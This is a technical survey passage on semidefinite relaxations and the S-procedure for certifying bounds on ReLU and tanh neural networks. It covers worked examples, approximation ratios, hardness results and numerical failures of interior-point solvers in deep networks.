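How far X can lean depends on the interval. For −9 ≤ x ≤ 1, the constraint is ‖X‖² ≤ 9 − 8⟨x⟩, which confines X to a ball of radius 5 around −4e. With h for the height of X, the relaxation then maximises

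½(h + √(9 − 8h)).

The maximum is at h = −7/8, where ‖X‖ = 4 and Y reaches a height of 25/16. The angle between X and e is then about 103°.

The same calculation covers every interval −a ≤ x ≤ 1, with √(a − (a − 1)h) as the square root. Up to a = 3, the maximum is at h = 1, where X = e, and the bound is exactly 1. For a > 3, an X of length (a − 1)/2 that is not parallel to e gives a larger value, and the certified bound becomes (a + 1)²/(8(a − 1)). Multipliers of 1/(2(a − 1)) for the interval and 2/(a − 1) for the ReLU equation prove this bound.

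| Interval | True maximum | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −4 to 1 | 1 | 1.04 |
| −9 to 1 | 1 | 1.56 |
| −19 to 1 | 1 | 2.78 |
| −99 to 1 | 1 | 12.76 |

For large a the bound grows roughly like a/8, so the loss can be arbitrarily large even with one neuron. For a neuron with zero bias, the exactness theorem of Azuma and colleagues requires the midpoint of the interval to be at least 0. In this family the bound is still exact for midpoints down to −1.

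When several neurons share inputs, their vectors depend on each other, and this is where the semidefinite program gains on the linear one. Raghunathan and colleagues use the example max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). With both inputs between −1 and 1, the true maximum is 2, while chords for the two neurons give 3. In the vector picture, X₁ and X₂ have length at most 1, and the greatest total height is

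e·X₁ + ½(‖X₁ + X₂‖ + ‖X₁ − X₂‖).

The squares of the two lengths in the bracket add up to 2‖X₁‖² + 2‖X₂‖², which is at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2. The semidefinite bound is therefore 1 + √2, or about 2.41. If both lengths could be 2, the total would again be 3. Setting X₁ equal to e and X₂ perpendicular to it attains the semidefinite bound. The remaining loss comes from X₂, which has length 1 but height 0.

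Gaps like this also occur beyond small examples. *(DNN)²* (2026) compared the standard semidefinite relaxation with exact answers on 100 ReLU networks and found significant gaps. The tighter relaxation it proposes matched the exact answer in 95% of cases.

### When the two programs disagree

A certified bound is never tighter than the value of Shor's relaxation, a fact called weak duality. Strong duality means that the two are equal, and it can fail. Consider minimising xy subject to −x² ≥ 0. The constraint forces x to be 0, so the true minimum is 0. Shor's relaxation also gives 0, because ⟨x²⟩ has to be 0 and a positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros in that whole row, which makes ⟨xy⟩ 0 as well. The S-procedure, however, proves no bound at all for this problem.

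The usual way to guarantee that the two values agree is to show that either the matrix problem or the certificate problem is strictly feasible. The matrix problem is strictly feasible if some positive definite Z satisfies the equations and strictly satisfies the inequalities. The certificate problem is strictly feasible if some choice of multipliers makes R positive definite, with positive multipliers for all the inequalities. Strict feasibility of the matrix problem also guarantees that some multipliers attain the best bound, provided the bound is finite.

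For a ReLU network on a box, the semidefinite program and its dual always have the same optimal value. The vector Y is never longer than the neuron's pre-activation vector, because it is a chord of a sphere with that vector as diameter. The box bounds the lengths of the input vectors, so it also bounds all the others, layer by layer. A semidefinite program whose allowed matrices form a bounded, nonempty set has the same optimal value as its dual. Any gap between the certified bound and the maximum under the listed constraints therefore comes only from dropping the rank condition.

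There may still be no multipliers that attain the bound. Suppose interval arithmetic has shown that a neuron is off for all allowed inputs, so both limits on its output y are 0. The interval constraint is then −y² ≥ 0, which no point satisfies strictly. As in the earlier example with −x² ≥ 0, the exact claim y ≤ 0 has no certificate, and the multipliers for y ≤ ε grow without limit as ε shrinks.

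Most solvers for semidefinite programs are interior-point methods, which move through positive definite matrices on both sides and stop when the two sides' values are nearly equal. Here the matrix side has no positive definite matrices, because ⟨y²⟩ is always 0.

### Interior-point vanishing in deep networks

Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, measured how strict feasibility changes with depth. They trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images shrunk to 5×5 pixels. For 50 cases per depth and dataset, they maximized the smallest eigenvalue over all feasible matrices. The program is strictly feasible if this maximum is positive. They used 512-bit arithmetic because ordinary rounding errors would have obscured the result.

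| Layers | Best smallest eigenvalue, digits | Runs finished, digits | Runs finished, clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 98% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 100% |
| 6 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 98% | 98% |
| 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 98% | 94% |
| 10 | about 0 | 18% | 26% |
| 12 | about 0 | 2% | 4% |
| 16 | about 0 | 0% | 0% |

Every two extra layers shrink the eigenvalue by a factor of 10 to 25. From ten layers on, the reported averages are slightly negative. This must be numerical error, because the matrix vvᵀ of any actual input is feasible and has no negative eigenvalue. So strict feasibility usually holds, though barely, up to eight layers, and from ten layers on the solver can no longer detect it.

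Ueda and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is the inactive neuron described above, which forces a zero onto the diagonal. They delete all neurons whose computed upper limit is 0, but fast bounding methods miss some inactive neurons. The explanation is incomplete because, when the computed limit is positive, the relaxation may allow ⟨y²⟩ to be positive even if the real neuron always outputs 0. The second is a theorem that bounds the smallest eigenvalue from above by a multiple of the squared weights and bias of any single neuron, so one neuron with small weights can push the eigenvalue towards 0.

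The average of vvᵀ over many allowed inputs satisfies all the constraints, and it is positive definite unless some fixed linear equation links the inputs and the neurons' outputs throughout the box. If there is no such equation and every neuron switches on and off somewhere in the box, the average also satisfies the inequalities strictly, and the problem can't arise. The cases to worry about are therefore neurons that never switch and neurons whose outputs are, or nearly are, linear combinations of others.

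To see what this does to verification, Ueda and colleagues ran the semidefinite programs themselves on full-size digits with an ordinary-precision solver. They counted a run as a success if the two sides agreed to within 10⁻⁶. SDP-IP is the original program of Raghunathan and colleagues, and LayerSDP is a later version that exploits the layer structure and adds linear constraints. The other columns are five remedies:

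- B-Remove drops the upper and lower limits on the hidden neurons.
- ε-SDP lets each ReLU equation be off by 0.01.
- LeakySDP enlarges the region that each neuron's constraints allow, by including slightly negative outputs.
- D-Scale rescales the matrix, and W-Scale rescales the network's weights.

| Layers | SDP-IP | LayerSDP | B-Remove | ε-SDP | LeakySDP | D-Scale | W-Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
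| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 66% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five remedies keep the bounds sound. The older methods failed on 41% of the problems, and B-Remove, which amounts to setting some multipliers to 0, solved 88% of those. Rescaling helped little, which is unsurprising because it turns one singular matrix into another. In ε-SDP, each neuron adds 0.01 times the size of its multiplier to the bound, which discourages huge multipliers but also weakens the result.

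These success rates probably understate how many properties one could certify. A run that stops early can still yield a valid certificate, and a bound that is off by a thousandth is often good enough. But the certificate is valid only if the remainder matrix is actually positive semidefinite. Ueda and colleagues avoided the commercial solver MOSEK partly because its settings can allow small negative eigenvalues.

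They also tested four networks from earlier verification research, with two to nine layers of 100 neurons, and concluded that the problem affects all of them. The evidence for this is weak because they solved only one case per network, in ordinary precision. Two of the two-layer networks also had eigenvalues of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, both above the average for the two-layer digit networks that they count as strictly feasible. Only the two adversarially trained networks, one of which has nine layers, had eigenvalues below 0.

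A more principled remedy is facial reduction, which rewrites the program in fewer dimensions until it has an interior again. The simplest case is substituting y = 0 for an inactive neuron. In general, each step requires solving another semidefinite program, which may also be numerically unstable. Ueda and colleagues did not try the method.

B-Remove is much simpler, but it is unclear whether it is a good idea for larger networks. Ueda and colleagues found that it hardly worsened the bound, and they call the limits on hidden neurons harmful. Raghunathan and colleagues had found the opposite, since their program left more than 90% of test images uncertified without constraints of this kind. In the vector picture, such limits keep the hidden neurons' vectors short, which stops them from leaning far in the next layer. The multi-layer network of Raghunathan and colleagues was also larger, with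 hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons instead of 20 each. Ueda and colleagues compared bounds only on problems that every method had solved, which excludes almost all networks with ten or more layers. Their comparison therefore gives little evidence of how much B-Remove loosens the bound for deep networks, where it is most needed.

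## How the loss grows with the number of constraints

The S-procedure is lossless for a single neuron on the interval −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 but lossy on a lopsided one such as −9 ≤ x ≤ 1. With several neurons that share inputs, it can be lossy even when the input set is symmetric. For networks that sum absolute values, one can calculate this loss by hand.

### Absolute values on a disc

Take K unit vectors w₁, …, w_K in the plane, with K ≥ 2, each turned by 180°/K from the one before. For each vector, two ReLUs with pre-activations wᵢ·x and −wᵢ·x return yᵢ and yᵢ′, which add up to |wᵢ·x|. The network has 2K neurons, its output is

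f(x) = |w₁·x| + … + |w_K·x|,

and its input x ranges over the unit disc.

To find the true maximum, we fix an x and reverse every wᵢ for which wᵢ·x is negative. The output is then the dot product of x with the sum of the K vectors, which is at most the length of that sum. The vectors now all point into the same half-plane, still 180°/K apart. Placed end to end, they form half the boundary of a regular polygon with 2K sides of length 1, and their sum joins two opposite corners. The sum has length 1/sin(π/(2K)), and an x pointing in its direction attains this value. For K = 3, the polygon is a hexagon and the maximum is 2.

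For the certificate, give each ReLU equation the multiplier λ and the disc constraint the multiplier τ. With sᵢ = yᵢ + yᵢ′ and tᵢ = yᵢ − yᵢ′, the two equations of a pair add up to

yᵢ(wᵢ·x − yᵢ) + yᵢ′(−wᵢ·x − yᵢ′) = tᵢ(wᵢ·x) − ½sᵢ² − ½tᵢ².

Completing the squares turns the remainder for the claim f ≤ d into

d − τ − K/(2λ) + (λ/2) Σ (sᵢ − 1/λ)² + (λ/2) Σ (tᵢ − wᵢ·x)² + τ‖x‖² − (λ/2) Σ (wᵢ·x)².

Because the vectors are evenly spaced, Σ (wᵢ·x)² equals (K/2)‖x‖² for every x. The last two terms therefore cancel if τ = λK/4, and the remainder is nonnegative as long as d is at least λK/4 + K/(2λ). This is smallest at λ = √2, where it equals K/√2. For K = 3, all ReLU multipliers are √2, the disc multiplier is 3√2/4, and the certificate is

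3/√2 − f = (3√2/4)(1 − ‖x‖²) + √2 · (the six ReLU terms) + (1/√2) Σ [(sᵢ − 1/√2)² + (tᵢ − wᵢ·x)²].

It proves f ≤ 2.121, although the true maximum is 2.

The following mixture shows that no choice of multipliers gives a better bound. Let x be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) or (0, −1), each with probability ¼. In all four cases, let sᵢ = 1/√2 and tᵢ = wᵢ·x. The product yᵢ(wᵢ·x − yᵢ) is then ¼((wᵢ·x)² − ½), which averages 0 because (wᵢ·x)² averages ½, and the same holds for yᵢ′. Every pre-activation averages 0, every neuron's output has a positive average, and ‖x‖² is 1, so the mixture satisfies all the constraints on average. Its output is K/√2.

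| K | Neurons | True maximum | Certified bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2.121 | 1.061 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.613 | 2.828 | 1.082 |
| 8 | 16 | 5.126 | 5.657 | 1.104 |
| Limit | | | | 1.111 |

The ratio levels off at π/(2√2), but the difference between the two values keeps growing by about 0.07 for each additional pair of neurons.

The bound K/√2 also follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since the sum of K numbers is at most √K times the square root of the sum of their squares. Equality requires all the |wᵢ·x| to be the same. For K = 2, this happens when x lies halfway between the two vectors. For K ≥ 3, no single x in the disc achieves equality, but a mixture of points does, because only the average of (wᵢ·x)² over the mixture has to be the same for every i.

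The ratio grows with the dimension n. With many evenly spread directions, multipliers of √n give the bound K/√n, while the true maximum is close to K times the average absolute value of one coordinate of a random unit vector. The ratio is 1.111 for n = 2, 1.155 for n = 3 and 1.222 for n = 10, and it tends to √(π/2), about 1.253. In high dimensions such a coordinate is nearly normally distributed, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is √(2/π) times its root mean square.

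### A ceiling on the ratio

No choice of vectors makes the ratio larger than √(π/2), however many there are and whatever their lengths. To see why, average the two ReLU equations of a pair. They give

⟨sᵢ²⟩ = ⟨2tᵢ(wᵢ·x) − tᵢ²⟩ ≤ ⟨(wᵢ·x)²⟩,

so the average of sᵢ is at most the root mean square of wᵢ·x. Conversely, some mixture makes them equal for all i at once, as in the example above. The certified bound D is therefore the largest possible sum of these root mean squares over all random x with ⟨‖x‖²⟩ ≤ 1.

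A normally distributed x with mean 0 and the same average products ⟨xⱼxₖ⟩ as the best such x has average output √(2/π)·D. Some draws fall outside the ball, but multiplying x by a positive number multiplies f(x) by the same number, so f(x) ≤ V‖x‖ for every x, where V is the true maximum on the ball. Since ‖x‖ is at most 1 on average, the average output is at most V. Hence D ≤ √(π/2)·V.

Maximising such a sum of absolute values over a ball is called the little Grothendieck problem. Briët, Regev and Saket (2014), in *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem*, proved that approximating it within any factor smaller than √(π/2) is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better factor for these networks, even with additional constraints. The S-procedure already guarantees a factor of √(π/2) with three constraints per neuron and one for the ball.

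The reduction uses the average of |±a₁ ± a₂ … ± aₙ| over all choices of signs. This average is 1 for a unit vector with a single nonzero entry and, by the central limit theorem, close to √(2/π) for one with only small entries. The reduction starts from a graph labelling problem and represents each vertex's label by a vector with a single nonzero entry. If a perfect labelling exists, all the averages can be 1. Otherwise most of the vectors must have many small entries, and the total falls to about √(2/π) times what a perfect labelling would give.

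### Randomized rounding

To prove the upper bound, one draws a random point using the solution of the semidefinite program and converts it into a feasible point. Most of the known bounds on the S-procedure's loss rely on this technique, called randomized rounding.

In 1998 Yurii Nesterov applied random rounding to the problem of maximising xᵀAx when every coordinate of x is 1 or −1 and A is positive semidefinite. The semidefinite program gives a matrix X with ones on its diagonal. The rounding step draws a normal vector with covariance X and keeps only the signs of its entries. The product of signs i and j averages (2/π) arcsin Xᵢⱼ. The matrix with entries arcsin Xᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ is positive semidefinite, because the power series of arcsin has no negative coefficients. The average value of xᵀAx is therefore at least 2/π times the semidefinite bound, so the bound is at most π/2 (about 1.571) times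 the true maximum. The same holds on the box −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, because xᵀAx is convex and attains its maximum at a corner.

*Approximation algorithms for noncommutative CSPs* (2023) notes that Nesterov's constant is sharp unless P = NP. For the special case of finding the heaviest cut in a graph with nonnegative weights, it gives Michel Goemans and David Williamson's better constant, 0.878, so the semidefinite bound is at most about 14% too high.

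Even if A is not positive semidefinite, the ratio is bounded when the signs form two groups and the function contains only products between the groups. Grothendieck's inequality says that the ratio is then at most a constant K_G, whatever the size of the problem. The exact value of K_G is unknown, but Briët and colleagues give a lower bound of about 1.676, and Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) give an upper bound of 1.783 in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio than K_G if the Unique Games conjecture, an unproven hypothesis about the difficulty of certain labelling problems, is true.

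Wang and colleagues apply this to how fast a network's output can change when every pixel may change by the same small amount. For one hidden layer, they let each neuron's slope be 0 or 1 independently of the others. The largest rate of change is then the maximum of the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Ay, where A combines the two layers' weights and y is a list of zeros and ones. Replacing each absolute value by a sign times the entry gives one group of signs, and writing y as (1 + β)/2 gives the other. The resulting semidefinite bound is at most K_G times the maximum. (For changes of limited Euclidean length, the LipSDP bound is within √(π/2).)

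### Logarithmic bounds for ellipsoids

For an arbitrary symmetric matrix A, no constant factor bounds the loss for every number of constraints. *On maximization of quadratic form over intersection of ellipsoids with common center* (Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky, 1999) considers the maximum of xᵀAx subject to m constraints xᵀAₖx ≤ 1, where each Aₖ is positive semidefinite and their sum is positive definite. This means x must lie in m ellipsoids centered at the origin, some of which may extend infinitely far in some directions. For this problem, the semidefinite bound is at most 2 ln(2m²) times the true maximum. This factor is 10.6 for ten constraints and 19.8 for a hundred.

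Their proof also uses random rounding. Let S be the semidefinite bound and X the optimal matrix. Some factorization X = UUᵀ makes the objective at x = Uξ a weighted sum of the squares ξⱼ². If every ξⱼ is 1 or −1, the objective equals S, so the signs affect only the constraints. With random signs, each constraint value xᵀAₖx averages at most 1 and exceeds α with probability below 2μe^(−α/2), where μ is at most m. For α = 2 ln(2mμ), these m probabilities add up to less than 1, so some choice of signs keeps every constraint value at or below α. Dividing x by √α then gives a point that satisfies every constraint and has objective S/α.

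Nemirovski and colleagues also show that the logarithmic growth in m is unavoidable in the worst case, but structure in the problem can prevent it. Hermelin, Kellerhals and colleagues (2020), in *Approximating Sparse Quadratic Programs*, describe results for the problem in which each variable is 1 or −1 and A is arbitrary except for a zero diagonal. The problem's graph has one node per variable and an edge for each product that occurs in xᵀAx. The ratio is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of colours needed to give neighbouring nodes different colours. A planar graph needs at most four colours, so its ratio stays bounded however many variables there are. For general graphs, the ratio is of order log n. According to *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (2011), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio of (log n)^γ for any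 γ below 1/6, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. This does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with a better guarantee than the semidefinite program.

The loss also depends on whether we maximise or minimise. Suppose we minimise ‖x‖² subject to (wᵢ·x)² ≥ 1 for m evenly spaced directions in the plane. The semidefinite bound is 2 for every m. But some wᵢ is always nearly perpendicular to x, so x must be long to satisfy that constraint, and the true minimum is 1/sin²(π/2m), which grows like m². He, Luo and colleagues (2008), in *Semidefinite Relaxation Bounds for Indefinite Homogeneous Quadratic Optimization*, cite an upper limit of 27(m + 1)²/π on the ratio of the true minimum to the semidefinite bound for problems of this kind, so the ratio can't grow faster than order m².

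### The approximate S-lemma

When the S-lemma applies and no multiplier exists, some allowed point violates the claim. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, proved a weaker version for several constraints, which they call the approximate S-lemma. They were studying designs that must satisfy a quadratic inequality for all values of some uncertain data y, where y lies in an intersection of ellipsoids yᵀQₖy ≤ 1. If the S-procedure can't prove the inequality, it fails for some y in the same region enlarged by the factor

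ρ = √(2 ln(6 · (the sum of the ranks of the Qₖ))).

The inequality may contain linear terms. Since the region is symmetric about the origin, multiplying these terms by an extra variable t with t² ≤ 1 does not change the maximum.

For a box with 784 coordinates, the formula gives ρ = 4.1. Ben-Tal and colleagues found a better constant for boxes, π/2, which does not depend on the dimension. It applies to a network when no neuron switches on or off within the input box, so that the output is an affine function of the input. If the S-procedure fails to prove that the output stays within a certain distance of a target, the same affine function exceeds that distance somewhere in a box π/2 times as large.

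The guarantee gets much worse when the ellipsoids have different centres. Hsia, Wang and Xu (2014), in *An Improved Analysis of Semidefinite Approximation Bound for Nonconvex Nonhomogeneous Quadratic Optimization*, write each constraint as ‖Fₖx + gₖ‖² ≤ 1 and let γ be the largest ‖gₖ‖, which has to be below 1. They compare how far the true optimum and the semidefinite bound lie from the value at x = 0. The ratio is at most

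(√r + γ)²/(1 − γ)²,

where r grows like √(2m). An earlier theorem by Paul Tseng had m in place of r. For a hundred constraints with γ = 0, the improvement is from 100 to 13. It comes from Pataki's rank count, which says that some optimal matrix has rank at most r. This matrix splits into at most r points, and the one with the most weight is never too far outside the region. When γ approaches 1, the guarantee becomes useless. The interval from −9 to 1 corresponds to γ = 0.8, since one can write it as ((x + 4)/5)² ≤ 1.

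### Indefinite constraints

All the constraints so far limit the size of x in some directions and leave it free in others. A constraint xᵀA₀x ≤ 1 with an indefinite matrix, such as x₁² − x₂² ≤ 1, also lets x₁ be large when x₂ is large. Ben-Tal and colleagues allowed one such constraint, but their bound then grew with the dimension n. The bound that He and colleagues later obtained, 2 ln(174mμ) with μ ≤ m as before, does not depend on n. It requires some nonnegative combination of the constraint matrices to be positive definite.

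The improvement comes from a better bound on how often random signs keep an indefinite constraint's value at or below its average. In the rounding argument, this value can vary so much that its probability of exceeding α isn't small, but it is enough for the value to be at or below its average reasonably often. Ben-Tal and colleagues had proved that this happens with probability at least 1/(8n²) and conjectured a bound of ¼. Later, He and colleagues proved that the probability is more than 1/87 in every dimension. The other constraints' failure probabilities then only have to add up to less than 1/87, which requires a larger constant inside the logarithm.

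This argument breaks down with two indefinite constraints, since each might fail with probability 86/87 and together they could rule out every choice of signs. The theorem breaks down as well. He and colleagues give the example of maximising x₁x₂ + x₁² subject to

x₁x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁² − x₂² ≤ 1.

The true maximum is (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618. For a certificate with multipliers a and b, the remainder is

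d − x₁x₂ − x₁² − a(1 − x₁x₂) − b(1 − x₁² + x₂²).

The coefficient of x₂² is −b, so b must be 0. But the coefficient of x₁² is b − 1, so b must be at least 1. No multipliers work for any d, so the ratio is infinite.

In this example no combination of the constraints is positive definite, but requiring one doesn't solve the problem. With three indefinite constraints, He and colleagues maximise x₁² + x₂²/M subject to

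Mx₁x₂ + x₂² ≤ 1, −Mx₁x₂ + x₂² ≤ 1 and M(x₁² − x₂²) ≤ 1.

The first two constraints force the product x₁x₂ to be small, and the true maximum is at most 2.618/M. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) each violate one of these two constraints by M, but in an equal mixture their products cancel and all three constraints hold on average. The mixture's objective is 1 + 1/M. For M = 100, the certified bound is therefore at least 1.01, while the true maximum is at most 0.027.

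When several constraints are indefinite, any bound on the ratio must depend on the problem's data. He et al. prove a bound that grows with the size of the matrices AₖX, where X solves the semidefinite program, so it can be calculated only after solving that program. In the example above, both the bound and the actual ratio grow in proportion to M.

### Why these theorems do not cover networks

The logarithmic theorems allow only one indefinite constraint in total, but a network has one for every neuron, because a ReLU's equation is indefinite. No similar theorem for ReLU networks can bound the ratio using only the number of constraints. The single neuron on −99 ≤ x ≤ 1 has four constraints and a ratio of 12.76, and lengthening the interval can make the ratio arbitrarily large without adding constraints.

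Lopsided intervals are not the only cause. The sums of absolute values have a ratio of at most √(π/2) because all their output weights are positive. Negative weights remove this protection. Consider the network

|x₁ − x₃| − |x₁ − x₂| − |x₂ − x₃|

with all three inputs between −1 and 1. By the triangle inequality, its output is never positive, and the true maximum is 0. The certified bound is 2. To see this, mix the inputs (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) equally. Let the two neurons for |x₁ − x₃| behave correctly, so that their outputs add up to 2, and let the other four neurons always return 0. These four violate y ≥ z at one of the two inputs, but their pre-activations average 0, so the constraint holds on average. The two subtracted terms vanish, which leaves 2. The bound can't be higher, because multipliers of ½ prove |x₁ − x₃| ≤ 2 and the constraints y ≥ 0 take care of the other terms.

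The loss also depends on how the problem is written. Adding 1 to this network's output raises the true maximum to 1 and the certified bound to 3. At the corners of the box, |xᵢ − xⱼ| equals 1 − xᵢxⱼ, so the new output equals x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₃ there. The network attains its maximum at a corner, so maximising this quadratic function on the same box is the same problem. The theorem of Nemirovski and colleagues covers the quadratic version because its only constraints are xᵢ² ≤ 1. Its certified bound is 1.5, half the bound obtained by describing the absolute values with ReLUs.

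The example also shows that the ratio of the bound to the maximum depends on where zero is. Adding a constant to the output changed the ratio from infinite to 3, while the difference between the bound and the maximum stayed at 2. This difference matters more for verifying a classifier, because one has to prove that a difference of scores is below 0, and a ratio is uninformative when the maximum is negative. Ratios suit Lipschitz constants better because these are always positive.

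### Hardness of approximating a network's maximum

Unless P = NP, every efficient method has an unbounded ratio on ReLU networks with one hidden layer, as Froese and colleagues reported, so none can entirely avoid failures like that of the triangle network. The result applies to the S-procedure and to any method that adds a manageable number of constraints to it. The triangle network belongs to the family Σ wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| from the first section, for which deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-complete. Suppose a polynomial-time method always returned a bound between the true maximum and C times the true maximum, for some fixed C. It would return 0 when the maximum is 0 and a positive number otherwise, and so would solve the NP-complete problem.

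How closely one can efficiently approximate a Lipschitz constant depends on which quantity one computes and how one measures changes to the input. Wang and colleagues report a theorem by Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis that approximating a ReLU network's actual Lipschitz constant within a constant factor is NP-hard when every pixel may change by up to the same amount. This is consistent with the factor K_G above, which applies to a simpler quantity that lets every neuron switch on or off independently, even in combinations that no input produces. For one hidden layer, this simpler quantity can be approximated within K_G in polynomial time, but not arbitrarily closely unless P = NP. If one measures changes by the p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values raised to the power p) with p between 1 and 2, even the simpler quantity is hard to approximate within almost polynomial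 factors.

### Fixed networks, worst cases and typical cases

For a fixed network, adding a valid constraint never worsens the certified bound, because the solver can give it the multiplier 0. The new constraint may remove the entire loss, as y(1 − x) ≥ 0 does for the neuron on −9 ≤ x ≤ 1. The factor in the theorems still grows with the logarithm of m, because larger values of m include harder problems.

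Adding neurons changes the problem, but allowing more of them never lowers the largest possible ratio, because a network keeps its ratio when one adds neurons whose outputs the last layer ignores. The difference can grow without any new interaction between neurons. Adding up the outputs of N copies of a network, each with its own inputs, multiplies the difference by N and leaves the ratio unchanged.

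The loss on typical problems can be far smaller than in the worst case. He et al. generated thousands of random maximisation problems with ten variables and up to a hundred constraints. When a single constraint was indefinite, the semidefinite bound was close to the value of the best point they found by rounding. When 10% of the constraints were indefinite, the ratio of the bound to that value was somewhat larger. However, these problems used random matrices and did not model neural networks.

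Wang and colleagues bounded how fast the score for one digit can change when every pixel may change equally, in networks trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Their program for deeper networks uses the S-procedure with the slope constraints of LipSDP. For comparison, they checked every pattern of active neurons in the smallest networks and calculated the rate of change at 200,000 random inputs in the larger ones.

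| Network | Certified bound | Comparison value | Product of matrix norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 16 neurons | 185.18 | 175.24 (exact) | 578.54 |
| One hidden layer, 256 neurons | 425.04 | at least 306.98 | 2,697.38 |
| Eight layers, 64 neurons in each hidden layer | 8,327.2 | at least 1,130.6 | 82,370,000 |

For 16 neurons, the bound is 5.7% too high, while the theorem with the factor K_G allows an error of up to 78%. For 256 neurons, the bound is at most 38% too high. For the eight-layer network, the bound is 7.4 times the largest value found at random inputs, but these inputs may miss the steepest points, so the actual loss could be much smaller. The K_G theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it gives no guarantee for this network.

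## Separating the error of the constraints from the error of the S-procedure

The certified bound for the eight-layer network of Wang and colleagues is 7.4 times the steepest sampled slope. Some of this gap may be due to the sampling. The rest is error in the bound, which has two possible sources. The constraints may allow activations that the network never produces, or the S-procedure may fail to prove the best bound that the constraints imply.

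### Three values and two errors

Three numbers separate these sources:

- The true value is the network's actual maximum over the allowed inputs.
- The constraint-set value is the maximum over all points that satisfy the listed constraints, including points that no input produces.
- The certified bound is the best bound that the S-procedure proves from those constraints.

The network's activations satisfy the constraints, so the constraint-set value is at least the true value. A certificate covers every point that satisfies the constraints, so the certified bound is at least the constraint-set value. The abstraction error is the constraint-set value minus the true value, and the relaxation error is the certified bound minus the constraint-set value.

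The true value, the constraint-set value and the certified bound each require a different method. Exact solvers find the true value for small networks. For ReLU networks, they often use mixed-integer programming, with a binary variable for whether each neuron is on or off. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) mentions LipMIP, which computes exact Lipschitz constants on a region in this way. For larger networks, an attack can give a lower bound on the true value by searching for inputs with a high output. Finding the constraint-set value requires global quadratic optimisation. A solver splits the region into smaller and smaller boxes and discards those that can't contain the maximum, which can take exponential time. The semidefinite program gives the certified bound.

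An attack and a semidefinite program together bound the total error, but they aren't enough to separate the error of the constraints from the error of the S-procedure. That also requires the optimal value over the constraint set, or an argument that determines it.

For ReLU networks, the three ReLU constraints describe each neuron exactly, so the constraint-set value equals the true value and the entire gap is relaxation error. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) gives an idea of its size by bounding the outputs of the ACAS Xu networks, a standard benchmark from aircraft collision avoidance. With the exact ReLU constraints and limits from interval arithmetic, the interval for the first output was 182.2 wide on average. Constraints that couple neurons in blocks of up to ten reduced this to 128.2, and tighter limits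 on the hidden neurons reduced it to 93.1. The exact description already implies these additional constraints and limits, so adding them did not change the constraint-set value, and the reduction of almost half the original width was all relaxation error. The additions raised the solver time per bound from 8.3 to 258 seconds, not counting the time for computing the tighter limits.

### Smooth activation functions

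No finite list of quadratic constraints describes tanh exactly, so some abstraction error is usually unavoidable. For one neuron y = tanh(x) with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the maximum of y is T = tanh(1), or about 0.762. The sector constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 places the curve between the lines y = 0 and y = x. It allows x = y = 1, so the constraint-set value is 1. The first one-neuron certificate for the ReLU also proves y ≤ 1 here. That bound is exact for the ReLU but about 0.238 too high for tanh, and all of this excess is abstraction error.

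The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1. Comparing (x, y) with the known point (1, T) therefore gives another valid constraint:

(y − T)((x − 1) − (y − T)) ≥ 0.

For x ≤ 1 it forces y − T to lie between x − 1 and 0, so y ≤ T. This removes the abstraction error, but the certified bound does not fall to T:

| Constraints besides −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | True value | Constraint-set value | Certified bound |
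|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | 0.762 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope from (1, T) | 0.762 | 0.762 | 1.012 |
| Both | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.943 |

Replacing the sector constraint by the slope constraint makes the bound worse, even though the description of the maximum becomes perfect. With both constraints, the certificate is

T(2 − T) − y = ½T(1 − x²) + (2T − 1)y(x − y) + (y − T)(x − 1 − y + T) + 2T(y − ½x − ½)².

The vector picture confirms that no other multipliers do better. Adding the slope constraint to the sector constraint lowers the abstraction error by 0.238 but the certified bound by only 0.057, because a relaxation error of 0.181 appears. (Interval arithmetic gives y ≤ T directly, so nobody needs this certificate for a single neuron. In a network, similar errors arise in sums of many neurons, where separate limits are not enough.)

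*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) proposes describing tanh more closely by intersecting several sectors whose lines pass through different points, or by adapting the sector to the neuron's input interval. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, tanh lies between the lines y = Tx and y = x. This narrower sector still allows x = y = 1, so it would not help in the example above.

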